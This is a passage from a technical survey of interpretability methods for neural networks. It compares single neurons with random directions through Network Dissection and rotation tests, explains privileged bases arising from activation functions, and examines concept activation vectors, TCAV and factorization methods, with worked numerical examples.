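Another defence of optimized images is that they can reveal how a unit responds to inputs missing from the data set. None of the three human experiments tested this, because all the queries came from photographs. A fair test would use drawings, unusual combinations of objects or images from a very different collection, and measure whether optimized references helped people predict the responses better than photographs did. The advantage is plausible but has not been measured. The existing results favour showing photographs first to someone who wants to predict a unit's response to ordinary images.

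### Newer networks and newer tests

Both experiments that included photographs used single channels of InceptionV1, and Borowski and colleagues left open whether their results would hold for other networks, other visualization methods or combinations of units. Fel and colleagues tested a newer network, a vision transformer, and participants found it significantly harder to predict than VGG16 or ResNet50. That result covers all participants, including those who saw no references, so the difference may lie partly in the queries.

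Fel and colleagues concluded that MACO helps people understand deeper models while the older method does not. They used a statistical model in which each type of reference gave the same benefit for all three networks. A model in which the benefits could differ fitted almost equally well after a penalty for its extra complexity (scores of 11,482 and 11,481, where lower is better). The study is therefore stronger evidence for an average benefit across the three networks than for a benefit for the transformer in particular.

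Larger networks do not appear to solve the problem by themselves. Geirhos and colleagues cite a later study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, among the evidence that people often struggle to make sense of feature visualizations.

The 2025 tests of VITAL and the 2026 tests of EnergyDPS, described earlier, measured whether pictures were recognizable or clearly showed a shared concept. They did not measure whether the pictures helped people predict a unit's responses. Pictures that clearly and consistently showed a grassy lawn could score well on either measure, even if the unit responds only to the dog standing on it. A forced-choice test would penalize that mistake whenever the lawn and the dog appeared in different queries.

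## Single neurons compared with random directions

The experiments with human participants used single channels or output classes, so they could not show whether a channel is a better target than any other direction in its layer. Repeating an analysis with random directions tests this directly. If the random directions do just as well, the analysis is not evidence that neurons are special.

### Top images for random directions

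Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ran this check on two networks using dataset examples. They searched images that the networks had not seen in training for those that most activated each neuron, and then for those that scored highest on random directions. One network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and the other was AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier.

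The top images for one MNIST neuron were 0s, 5s and 6s, which the researchers described as sharing a round lower stroke. For one random direction they were nearly all 5s, and for another they were 2s with a loop at the lower left. The top images for random directions in AlexNet also seemed to belong together. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole.

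The evidence was informal. They judged the images by eye, showed only four neurons and four random directions for MNIST, and did not count the directions that lacked a clear theme. Some of their descriptions were also loose. For example, "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke" would fit many digits besides a 5.

A more basic problem is that coherent top images are easy to get. The table below adds two more directions to the earlier two-neuron example.

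| Direction | Cats | Cars | Dogs | Top images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1: (1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 | Cats and cars |
| Neuron 2: (0, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 | Cats and dogs |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Cats |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 1.4 | 3.2 | −1.8 | Cars |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.4 | −3.2 | 1.8 | Dogs |

Apart from the two neurons, only one direction in the plane, (−0.6, −0.8), has a tie for first place. A random direction will almost certainly have top images of a single kind, and so will look more coherent than either neuron. Photographs of the same kind have similar activation vectors and therefore similar scores on every direction, so whichever kind lies furthest along a direction fills its top images. Coherent top images show that the layer groups similar images together, but not that the direction is special.

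### Counting detectors with Network Dissection

A stricter test would look at all the images and not only at the top few. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, built one from a collection of images called Broden, in which people or programs had labelled 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels. The method treats each unit (here, a whole channel) as a detector that tries to mark the same pixels:

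1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and find the level that only the top 0.5 percent of these activations exceed.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the area above that level.
3. For each concept, divide the area that the unit and the label both mark by the area that at least one of them marks, using totals over all the relevant images.
4. Take the concept with the highest overlap. If the overlap is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.
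5. Count the different concepts that have at least one detector. These are the layer's unique detectors.

Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 400, and 20 pixels are in both. The overlap is 20 / (100 + 400 − 20), or about 0.042, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though 80 percent of the pixels it marks are outside the label.

Bau and colleagues applied the test to conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that had learned to classify scenes. They then replaced the layer's 256 units with 256 perpendicular random directions by multiplying each activation vector h by a random rotation matrix Q. Each entry of Qh is a score on one of the new directions. The number of unique detectors fell by 80 percent after the rotation. If concepts lay along most directions, the rotation would have changed which concepts the test found but not how many.

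The rotation removes no information, because the next layer can multiply its input by the transpose Qᵀ and recover the original activations exactly (QᵀQh = h). In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) confirmed that a network can learn to use the rotated activations. They froze the layers up to conv5 and retrained the later ones from scratch, reaching 51.7 percent accuracy with the rotation and 51.9 percent without it. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one for scenes and one for ImageNet objects. The number of detectors fell in both networks, so the result did not depend on one particular choice of Q.

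Bau and colleagues also tried smaller rotations. A rotation of a 256-dimensional space turns 128 separate planes, each by its own angle. Raising Q to the power α multiplies each angle by α, so Q⁰·⁵ turns each plane half as far as Q. The number of unique detectors declined as α rose from 0 to 1, which suggests that directions close to a neuron still partly match the neuron's concept.

### How far the result depends on the threshold and the concepts

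A simplified calculation shows why rotation has such a large effect. Suppose lamps cover 0.3 percent of positions, and one neuron's activation is 8 higher wherever there is a lamp. Suppose also that all the neurons otherwise vary independently, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The 0.5 percent of positions where this neuron is most active then include practically all the lamps, so the overlap is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

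After a random rotation, each new unit is a weighted sum of 256 neurons. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is 1/16 in size. A lamp now raises a typical unit's score by at most 0.5, while the other neurons together still give that score a standard deviation of about 1. Only about 2 percent of lamp positions reach the top 0.5 percent, and the overlap is below 0.01.

A few of the new units will have larger weights on the lamp neuron by chance. The largest of 256 random weights is about 0.175, which gives an overlap of roughly 0.05. That unit would just qualify as a lamp detector at a threshold of 0.04 but not at 0.06. The 80 percent figure therefore depends on the threshold. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, which supports the ranking but doesn't establish the size of the drop.

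Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that nobody had explained the choice of 0.04. He points out that even the best examples overlap their concepts by only about 30 percent, that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, and that one network has as many as 37 units for "airplane". He doubts that these units represent concepts at all, since a match with a label does not show that the network uses the unit.

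Some of the low overlaps are a result of the method. Each unit can mark only about 0.5 percent of the total area, however well it detects something. Broden gives every pixel one of 11 colour names, so the average colour covers about 9 percent of the pixels. A unit that marked only pixels of one such colour would have an overlap of about 0.5/9, or 0.055. If a colour covered more than 12.5 percent of the pixels, no unit could reach an overlap of 0.04 with it. A low overlap can therefore mean that the concept is common, rather than that the unit detects it badly.

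The list of concepts has a similar effect, because any unit, original or rotated, counts as uninterpretable if it responds to something missing from Broden. Human raters found the method's labels much less reliable in early layers. For units they considered interpretable, they accepted 71 percent of its labels in conv5 but only 37 percent in the first layer, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there. They accepted 91 and 82 percent of the labels written by people for the same layers. The rotation test therefore shows that neurons match visible things named in Broden more often than random directions do, but it does not rule out coherent responses to things Broden does not name.

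The measure also counts distinct concepts, so 37 units that all detect airplanes add only one to the total. An 80 percent drop in unique detectors therefore does not necessarily mean that 80 percent of the units stopped matching any concept.

### Why both results can be right

Zhou, Bau and colleagues give the example that best reconciles the two studies. For each of five concepts, they compared the best neuron with the best direction from a random rotation. For most of the concepts, the neuron had better top images and higher overlap. For heads, the rotated direction's top images looked very consistent, but its overlap over the whole data set was lower than the neuron's.

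Szegedy and colleagues may therefore have been right that random directions have coherent top images, but those images did not justify concluding that neurons have no advantage. The later test found an advantage by including the many images below the top few. This explanation fits the experiments in *Feature Visualization*, where random directions sometimes gave interpretable pictures, but less often than neurons did.

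Doing better than random directions is also a low standard. In a layer with 256 neurons, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any direction a researcher might want to find. Even if every concept lay along a direction halfway between two neurons, neurons would do far better than chance, because each of those two would have a cosine of 0.71 with the concept's direction, compared with about 0.06 for a typical random direction. The rotation test does not establish whether directions chosen by some other method would do better than neurons. O'Mahony and colleagues' separation of apples from sports scenes suggests that some would.

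### What makes the neuron axes different

The usual explanation for the neurons' advantage is that the nonlinear activation function, which in these image networks is usually ReLU, creates a privileged basis. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, made the explanation exact. They asked which invertible matrices A have a matching matrix B such that

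ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for every vector x

If such a B exists, changing the coordinates with A before the ReLU has the same effect as applying B after it, and the next layer can undo B.

A rotation by 45 degrees fails this test. ReLU turns both (3, −1) and (3, −2) into (3, 0). If the rotation comes first, the vectors become (2.83, 1.41) and (3.54, 0.71). All entries are positive, so ReLU leaves both vectors unchanged. No matrix B can map (3, 0) to both of them.

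Swapping the two neurons causes no such problem, and neither does doubling one of them, because ReLU(2x) = 2 ReLU(x). Godfrey and colleagues prove that, for ReLU, the matrices that pass the test are exactly those that reorder the neurons and multiply them by positive numbers. These changes move each neuron axis onto a neuron axis, and any finite set of directions that they all preserve contains only the axes and their opposites. If a layer has no activation function, every invertible matrix passes, so the arithmetic singles out no directions.

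They tested this on a small image network. They changed the coordinates just before a ReLU, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the rest. Reordering and rescaling the neurons reduced accuracy much less than a random rotation did. Zhou, Bau and colleagues got a different result in their retraining test because they rotated the activations after the ReLU, where the next layer can undo the rotation.

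Another experiment tested whether separately trained networks share the same axes. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another that had started from different random weights. Accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points at most layers when the join could only reorder and rescale neurons, and it hardly fell when the join could be any linear map. Much of the structure the networks share therefore matches between individual neurons, but some of it is spread over combinations of neurons.

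These results concern what the architecture allows. Whether training actually places concepts on the neuron axes is an empirical question.

### Layers without an activation function

Godfrey and colleagues addressed that question by repeating the rotation test on three ImageNet classifiers. In each, a block of layers adds its output to its input. The first classifier, a standard ResNet-50, applies a ReLU after this addition. The second is a ResNet-50 that they trained without that ReLU, and the third is ConvNeXt, which has no activation function there.

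| Network | Function after the addition | Interpretable units after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | Fewer |
| Modified ResNet-50 | None | About the same |
| ConvNeXt | None | More |

The comparison between the two versions of ResNet-50 is the most informative, because the networks differ mainly in the ReLU. It supports the idea that the neurons' advantage comes from the activation function rather than from something more general about training.

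However, both networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, so rotation could not reduce the number by as much. Random directions in these networks did not match many concepts either, so removing the ReLU did more than move concepts from the neuron axes to random directions. The concepts may lie along particular directions that a random rotation is very unlikely to find. The increase in ConvNeXt is harder to explain. Rotation should make no difference if the layer treats all directions alike, so an increase suggests that some other part of the network or its training makes the neuron axes less interpretable than the average direction.

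One candidate is normalization, which rescales activations during training. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found that an AlexNet with batch normalization at each convolutional layer had far fewer unique detectors than the standard version, although its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5 against about 50 percent). Their intuition, which they did not test separately, is that normalization smooths out differences in scale between neurons and so makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

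### Moving the privileged directions

If the activation function makes neurons special, then applying it along other directions should make those directions special instead. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this with small autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and then rebuild it. The networks applied the tanh function, which squeezes numbers to between −1 and 1, along chosen directions that rarely matched the neurons. To exclude other influences, Bird also chose a simple optimizer and starting weights that treat all directions alike.

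The method rotates a probe vector through a full circle in the plane containing two of the chosen directions. At each angle, it measures the share of activation vectors that lie within about 26 degrees of the probe (a cosine of at least 0.9). If activations gather around the chosen directions, this share rises each time the probe passes one of them.

Before training, the counts were very low at every angle. After training, they rose and fell as the probe passed the chosen directions. In some planes, about 90 percent of the data set lay close to one of these directions, while many other planes contained almost no data. The pattern disappeared when Bird turned the probe between random directions. Turning it between the ordinary neuron axes produced only one small peak, which Bird considered insignificant. The measured layer came before the first activation function, so the function could not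 have aligned the activations directly. The earlier weights must have adapted to it during training.

This is good evidence that activations gather around the directions that the activation function singles out, at least in small networks, but it doesn't show that these directions carry meaning. Bird looked for meaning separately, in a few hand-picked directions from a network trained on the CIFAR photographs. One direction had ships and aeroplanes at one end and frogs and horses at the other, which Bird interprets as water or sky against woodland. Another seemed to respond to eyes, and perhaps also to car headlights. Bird calls these findings preliminary, and they rely on judgement by eye, as the 2013 experiments did.

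### Removing the privileged directions

A follow-up compared networks that have privileged directions with networks that have none. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, used two versions of tanh. The ordinary version acts on each neuron separately. The isotropic version, which treats all directions alike, changes only the length of the activation vector:

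f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) × x / ‖x‖

For the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, the isotropic version gives approximately (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way. The ordinary version gives approximately (0.995, 0.999), turning the vector about 8 degrees towards the diagonal. For a vector along a neuron axis, such as (3, 0), the two versions agree.

Bird trained five autoencoders with each version of tanh on CIFAR photographs. With ordinary tanh, the activations gathered into narrow beams during training. With isotropic tanh, they stayed more evenly spread, and any clusters showed no consistent relation to the neuron axes. Two versions of leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, gave a similar contrast. Leaky ReLU and tanh have little in common except that they act on each neuron separately, so that property probably explains the difference.

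Some beams, however, ran diagonally between two neuron axes, and deeper networks also had beams at other angles. A researcher who looked only at single neurons would see such a beam as several neurons active together. An activation function can therefore organize a layer around its neurons without giving each neuron its own feature.

Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, works out what isotropic functions imply for the idea of a neuron. They satisfy f(Rx) = R f(x) for every rotation R, whereas ReLU allows only reordering and positive scaling. Consider a network that computes

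W₃ f(W₂ f(W₁x))

where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weight matrices. A standard result of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, writes the middle matrix as W₂ = RΛQᵀ. Here R and Q are rotations (possibly with a reflection), and Λ has nonzero entries only on its diagonal. Because f commutes with R and Qᵀ, the same network can be written as

(W₃R) f(Λ f((QᵀW₁)x))

The new network gives the same output as the original for every input, but each neuron in its middle layer receives input from only one neuron in the layer before. The original neurons and the new ones are equally valid descriptions of the network. In such a network, there is no more reason to study a picture of neuron 12 than a picture of any other direction, so the researcher must choose the axes in some other way. Bird suggests independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent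 over a data set.

Most networks in use are not isotropic. The 2025 comparison also covered only small autoencoders and measured clustering rather than meaning, so it does not show how much of the neurons' advantage in a large image classifier comes from the activation function.

### Neurons in language models

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain two kinds of coordinate that researchers call neurons. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which applies no activation function to its entries. Each layer also contains a wider hidden layer, which applies an activation function to each neuron separately. Godfrey and colleagues' argument implies that the hidden neurons should be privileged and that the residual stream's coordinates should be privileged only weakly or not at all. Bird notes that optimizers and normalization can also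 favour particular axes, and Adam, a common optimizer for language models, adjusts its steps separately for each weight.

This distinction helps explain some of the evidence against neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT misled annotators about as readily as neurons did, but they studied the output of the last layer, which belongs to the residual stream. The argument predicts no difference between neurons and random directions there, so the result is weak evidence about hidden neurons.

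The evidence for interpreting hidden neurons individually is weaker than their privileged position might suggest. Geva and colleagues found several patterns per neuron, and Huang and colleagues found that even the best-scoring names for neurons in GPT-2 XL poorly predicted when the neurons were active. Freiesleben cites studies that link single neurons to sentiment in text models and to space and time in large language models, but he considers the general case for single units weak. These examples also do not show how common such neurons are.

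Neither set of findings settles how neurons compare with other directions. A neuron with a poor name may still be easier to describe than a random direction, and many directions close to a well-named neuron may be equally good. Hidden neurons are practical to study because a researcher doesn't have to train a second model to find them and their activations are exact. The main argument against using them is superposition, which would put some features along other directions even when the basis is privileged.

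Whether a layer applies an activation function to each neuron is a useful first guide to what to visualize. If it does, neurons are a reasonable starting point. There is much less reason to start with the coordinates of a residual stream, so a researcher needs some other way to find directions there.

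## Directions learned from labelled examples

Instead of studying neurons, one can start with a concept, such as stripes, and look for the direction that separates images with stripes from images without them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) calls such a direction a concept activation vector, or CAV.

### From examples to a direction

The procedure has five steps:

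1. Collect images that show the concept (positives) and images that don't (negatives, usually chosen at random).
2. Run them all through the network and record their activation vectors h in one layer. In a convolutional network, h usually has an entry for every channel at every position.
3. Train a linear classifier, which learns weights w and a number b so that w · h + b is positive for images with the concept and negative for the rest.
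4. Divide w by its length. The result, v, is the CAV. It is perpendicular to the boundary where w · h + b = 0.
5. Visualize v by ranking photographs or optimizing an image, as for any other direction.

For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to learn a concept activation vector (CAV). To check that CAVs matched their labels, Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their cosine similarity to the CAV for "CEO", and the top three showed pinstripes. They also optimized images for the CAVs of corgis and knitted textures, and the results resembled those things. But a viewer who already knows the label can easily see the concept in the image. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that researchers closely examine directions found without labels but rarely question those that come with labels.

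### Testing whether the network uses the concept

A CAV shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but the network may not use that information. Testing with CAVs, or TCAV, measures how a small step along v would change the logit S(c) of a class:

sensitivity = ∇S(c) · v

Here ∇S(c) is the vector of derivatives of the logit with respect to each activation in the layer. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images with positive sensitivity. If a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9.

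A high score can occur by chance. In the last hidden layer, the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so its derivatives are the same for every image. Every CAV in that layer, even one from a meaningless set of pictures, therefore has a score of 0 or 1 unless its sensitivity is zero throughout. To guard against chance results, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times (typically 500) against different random negatives and keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5 in a t-test. In one layer of GoogLeNet, this removed a misleading result in which dots seemed important for zebras.

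The test is easy to pass with many runs. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error over 500 runs is about 0.009, so an average of 0.53 is enough to pass. The test also uses the same concept images in every run, so if all the pictures of stripes show clothing, it cannot reveal that the CAV partly represents clothing.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV in a case where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different share of wrong captions for each network. They then measured each network's accuracy without captions to see how much it relied on the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, both the accuracy and the TCAV score for the picture rose as the captions became less reliable.

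### Filter and pattern directions

Different methods can give very different directions from the same examples. Suppose a concept raises the average activation of neuron 1 by 1 and doesn't affect neuron 2, so the class means differ by (1, 0). Within each class, both neurons have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the concept.

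For normally distributed activations with the same covariance matrix Σ in both classes, the best linear detector is given by Fisher's formula:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activation vectors with and without the concept. In this example,

Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (1, −0.8) / 0.36

so the detector points along (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees from the difference of means. The detector subtracts neuron 2 because neuron 2 reveals much of the unrelated variation in neuron 1.

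| Direction | Difference between class averages | Standard deviation within a class | Correct classifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| (1, −0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 80% |

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the classifier's weights a filter and the difference of means a pattern. The filter is the best direction for detecting whether the concept is present, while the pattern is the direction in which the activations change when it is. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix Σ recovers the pattern; here, Σ(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0).

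The choice between the pattern direction (1, 0) and the filter direction (1, −0.8) affects what a visualization shows. Optimizing along the filter direction favors images that excite neuron 1 and suppress neuron 2, although the concept has nothing to do with neuron 2. The choice can also reverse a TCAV result. If the class logit has derivatives (0.5, 1) with respect to the two neurons, its sensitivity along the pattern direction is 0.5, which suggests that the concept supports the class. Along the filter direction, the sensitivity is proportional to 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which suggests that the concept counts against the class.

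Differences in scale between neurons cause another problem for filters. Suppose chance variation in a small sample gives a filter of (1, 0.01), which is almost exactly right. If neuron 1's activations were 1,000 times as large, the equivalent filter would be (0.001, 0.01), which points mostly along neuron 2. Rescaling the activations before training helps, but researchers often skip this step.

Pahde and colleagues compared the pattern and the filter on images to which they added a concept, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin. They treated the change in activations caused by adding the concept as the true concept direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three data sets, the pattern had a higher cosine similarity to this direction, but the filter separated the images better. This test favours the pattern, because the average of these changes is itself a difference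 of means. Still, it shows that a direction can detect a concept well and differ greatly from the change in activations that the concept causes.

### What the difference of means gains and loses

In theory the filter is the better detector, but it depends on the covariances between activations. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) used 60 concept images and 60 random ones at a time. The layer before the output of ResNet50 has 100,352 activations, so its covariance matrix has about five billion distinct entries, far too many to estimate from 120 images. Averaged over several layers of ResNet50, Fisher's formula gave 72 percent accuracy and the difference of means gave 89 percent. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 was an exception, with 89 percent for Fisher's formula and 83 percent for the difference of means.

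FastCAV takes the direction from the average of all the images to the average of the concept images. When the two sets are the same size, this is the pattern direction. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested it on eight networks and a collection of texture concepts, comparing it with the usual support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier with the widest-margin boundary. FastCAV was 46.4 times as fast on average and up to 63.6 times. For one large transformer, it computed a direction in 6 seconds, while the SVM took 302.

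| Measure | FastCAV | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, range over networks | 82–95% | 81–93% |
| Cosine between directions for one concept with different random negatives | 0.60–0.83 | 0.22–0.45 |

(The SVM figures cover seven networks, because the eighth would have taken more than four days.)

The second row matters more for visualization. On ResNet50, two SVM directions for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.40, an angle of about 66 degrees, so an image optimized for one of them may depend heavily on the particular negative examples. FastCAV is more stable partly because the average of the concept images never changes between runs. Any bias in those images also stays the same, so a stable direction can still be wrong. In TCAV tests with both methods, stripes appeared to matter for ladybirds in later layers of GoogLeNet. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that blades of grass in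 the photographs caused this.

### Directions across a boundary

A third recipe uses only the examples nearest the boundary between two concepts. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) finds pairs of activation vectors, one from each concept, that lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary. Each pair gives a unit vector pointing from the first concept to the second. The concept boundary vector is the direction with the highest average cosine similarity to these unit vectors. This recipe has a narrower purpose than the other two because it looks only for the small change that turns one concept into the other.

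Walker compared boundary vectors with CAVs in a 64-neuron layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits. For almost every pair of digits, a step along the boundary vector raised the target digit's logit more than a step along the CAV did. Changing the classification from 0 to 2 also took a smaller change to the activations with the boundary vector, both for the 0s used to compute it and for 0s far from the boundary.

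Boundary vectors were also more consistent than CAVs under addition. The vector from one digit to a second, plus the vector from the second to a third, should resemble the vector from the first to the third, and with boundary vectors it did so more often. Walker's comparison did not include differences of means, which pass this test exactly if they keep their original lengths, because (μ₂ − μ₁) + (μ₃ − μ₂) = μ₃ − μ₁.

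The advantage was less visible in pictures. Walker searched for the small change to an image of an 8 that would move its activations furthest towards the digit 0. With both kinds of vector, the change mainly removed ink from the centre, where the strokes of an 8 cross.

These concepts were also the network's own output classes, so the results may not carry over to other concepts, such as stripes. In a test on a vision transformer, the number of boundary pairs fell in later layers, which increases the risk that a few unusual examples determine the direction. The search for pairs is also slow on large sets, because its running time grows with the square of the number of examples.

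### Accurate classifiers with the wrong concept

All these methods can produce a direction that represents something other than its label. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on activations from a late layer of ResNet50 to detect 148 kinds of object, with 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. Every classifier separated its training images perfectly, which is unsurprising because a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling when the layer has far more dimensions than there are images.

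Accuracy on new images is more informative, but it can still mislead. To show this, the researchers deliberately trained classifiers on the wrong images:

1. Train an ordinary classifier for a concept, such as "horse".
2. Apply it to images without horses, and collect 50 that it mistakes for horses.
3. Train a second classifier to separate these mistakes from ordinary negatives.
4. Test both classifiers on real photographs with and without horses.

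The second classifier's training data contained no horses. Even so, classifiers trained this way averaged 74 percent accuracy across all the concepts, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary ones. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine of 0.62, while the ordinary directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear together, had a cosine of 0.44.

The experiment shows that a direction can reach 81 percent accuracy and still partly represent something other than the object. It doesn't show that most of the ordinary classifier's accuracy came from the background. That classifier had already scored the mistaken images highly, so the directions were bound to be somewhat similar. Some of the shared features may also belong to the object. For instance, the images mistaken for dogs often had features of other animals, and a direction for fur or legs would be useful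 for both.

### Measuring alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues proposed three kinds of measurement to replace ordinary accuracy. Hard accuracy is the accuracy after replacing the background of each test image with a random one. The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for a concept that comes from inside the object's outline. Augmentation robustness measures how little the score changes when someone alters an image without removing the concept, for example by flipping it:

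R = 1 − average of |v · Δh| / ‖Δh‖

where Δh is the change in the activation vector.

They also tried a method that trains on outlines of the objects. It chooses v so that each position's contribution to v · h predicts whether the object is at that position. In the table below, "pooled" methods sum each channel over all positions first, so a channel has the same weight everywhere in the image.

| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Evidence inside the object |
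|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% |
| Outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% |
| Classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| Outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 22.5% |
| Average of classifier and outlines, pooled | 84.8% | 58.6% | 20.5% |

Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy in the first two columns, so new backgrounds removed most of the classifiers' advantage over chance. The drop may exaggerate the classifiers' reliance on backgrounds, because new backgrounds could move most scores to the same side of a classifier's threshold. That would reduce its accuracy even if images with the object still scored higher than the rest.

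The robustness scores are harder to use because a high score is little evidence that a direction represents its concept. In a space of about 100,000 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any change in the activations and would score about 0.997. The ordinary classifiers scored 0.989 for flipped images and 0.938 for new backgrounds, and the published comparison has no random baseline.

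The difference of means did worst on hard accuracy, although it had matched the true direction best in the experiments of Pahde and colleagues. The likely reason is that they compared versions of the same image in which only the concept changed, whereas ordinary photographs of horses often also contain grass. A pattern removes variation unrelated to the label but keeps everything correlated with it. Suppose a horse raises neuron 1 by 1, grass raises neuron 2 by 1, and grass appears in 90 percent of the horse photographs but only 20 percent of the others. The class means then differ by (1, 0.7), so the pattern direction has a large grass component. If both neurons also have independent noise with a variance of 0.1, Fisher's formula gives a direction of about (1, 0.31), which has a smaller grass component.

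### What the optimized images revealed

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also optimized images for the learned directions, using an objective that depends only on the angle. The image for the "car" classifier contained pieces of road and vegetation. Images for "boat" showed water, and images for "horse" showed grass or hay. Both backgrounds were less prominent when the researchers had trained with outlines.

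The photographs that scored highest for "car" also showed streets and buildings, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found optimized images more useful for spotting such correlations. This somewhat supports the 2017 claim that optimization separates causes from correlations, though they relied on their own judgment of the pictures and did not test whether other people would notice the same problems.

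Heatmaps showed a problem that was not visible in the optimized images. The classifier for "building" often responded to an upper corner of the photograph, possibly because sky there would indicate an outdoor scene. Pooling made this much less common.

Even the contaminated directions partly captured their concepts. A step along the "dog" direction raised the predictions for dog breeds in about 70 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent for most other classes. Different recipes gave strongly correlated scores over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the reversal in the two-neuron example may be uncommon in practice.

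### Better labels and better negatives

Outlines reduce the influence of the background, but they work only for things with a definite place in the image. The resulting directions also tend to favour textures. For example, the directions for "car" favoured shiny metal over wheels. Pooling needs no extra labels and improved hard accuracy for every recipe in the table.

A more general remedy is to choose negatives that share the concept's usual surroundings. If 90 percent of the negatives in the horse example also contained grass, the class means would differ by (1, 0), and the grass would disappear from both the pattern and the filter. Kim and colleagues had already suggested a version of this called the relative CAV, which uses related concepts as negatives. To find a direction for stripes, they used pictures of dots and meshes as negatives, so that the classifier could not succeed just by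 detecting a texture. This also changes the meaning of the direction, which now represents what distinguishes stripes from dots and meshes.

It is also possible to correct a direction after training. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues subtracted the part of the "car" direction that lay along the direction learned from mistaken images, v′:

v − (v · v′)v′

Roads and plants became much less prominent in the optimized image. At the average cosine of 0.62, projecting one direction out of the other removes 38 percent of the vector's squared length, including any part of the real concept that the two directions share. Retraining with the mistaken images as negatives might avoid that loss, but the researchers did not compare the two approaches.

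With larger training sets, classifiers became more accurate and depended less on backgrounds, while differences of means hardly improved. If 99 of 100 horse photographs contain grass, the one without grass barely changes the average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that photograph.

None of these remedies can be used to find a concept that nobody has labelled. A researcher with photographs of cats could find a direction for cats in the layer that contains unit 55, but would learn nothing about cars unless they also suspected that cars mattered.

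## Directions found by clustering and factoring activations

A researcher who doesn't know which concepts to label can look for patterns in the activation vectors themselves. The starting point is a table A with one row per input and one column per neuron. As Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, point out, several common methods approximate this table by a product of two smaller ones:

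A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a direction in activation space, and each row of U gives the amount of each direction in one input. All the methods minimize the squared error ‖A − UWᵀ‖², but they place different restrictions on U and W.

| Method | Restriction | Assumption about the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The directions are perpendicular | Important features vary a lot and lie at right angles |
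| k-means | Each row of U has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | Each input belongs to one group |
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | U and W contain no negative numbers | Each input is a sum of parts that never cancel |

### Three answers for one small table

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and three photographs give the activation vectors (2, 0, 2), (0, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 2). With two parts, NMF finds (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0):

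(2, 0, 2) = 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 0 × (0, 1, 0)

(0, 3, 0) = 0 × (1, 0, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 0)

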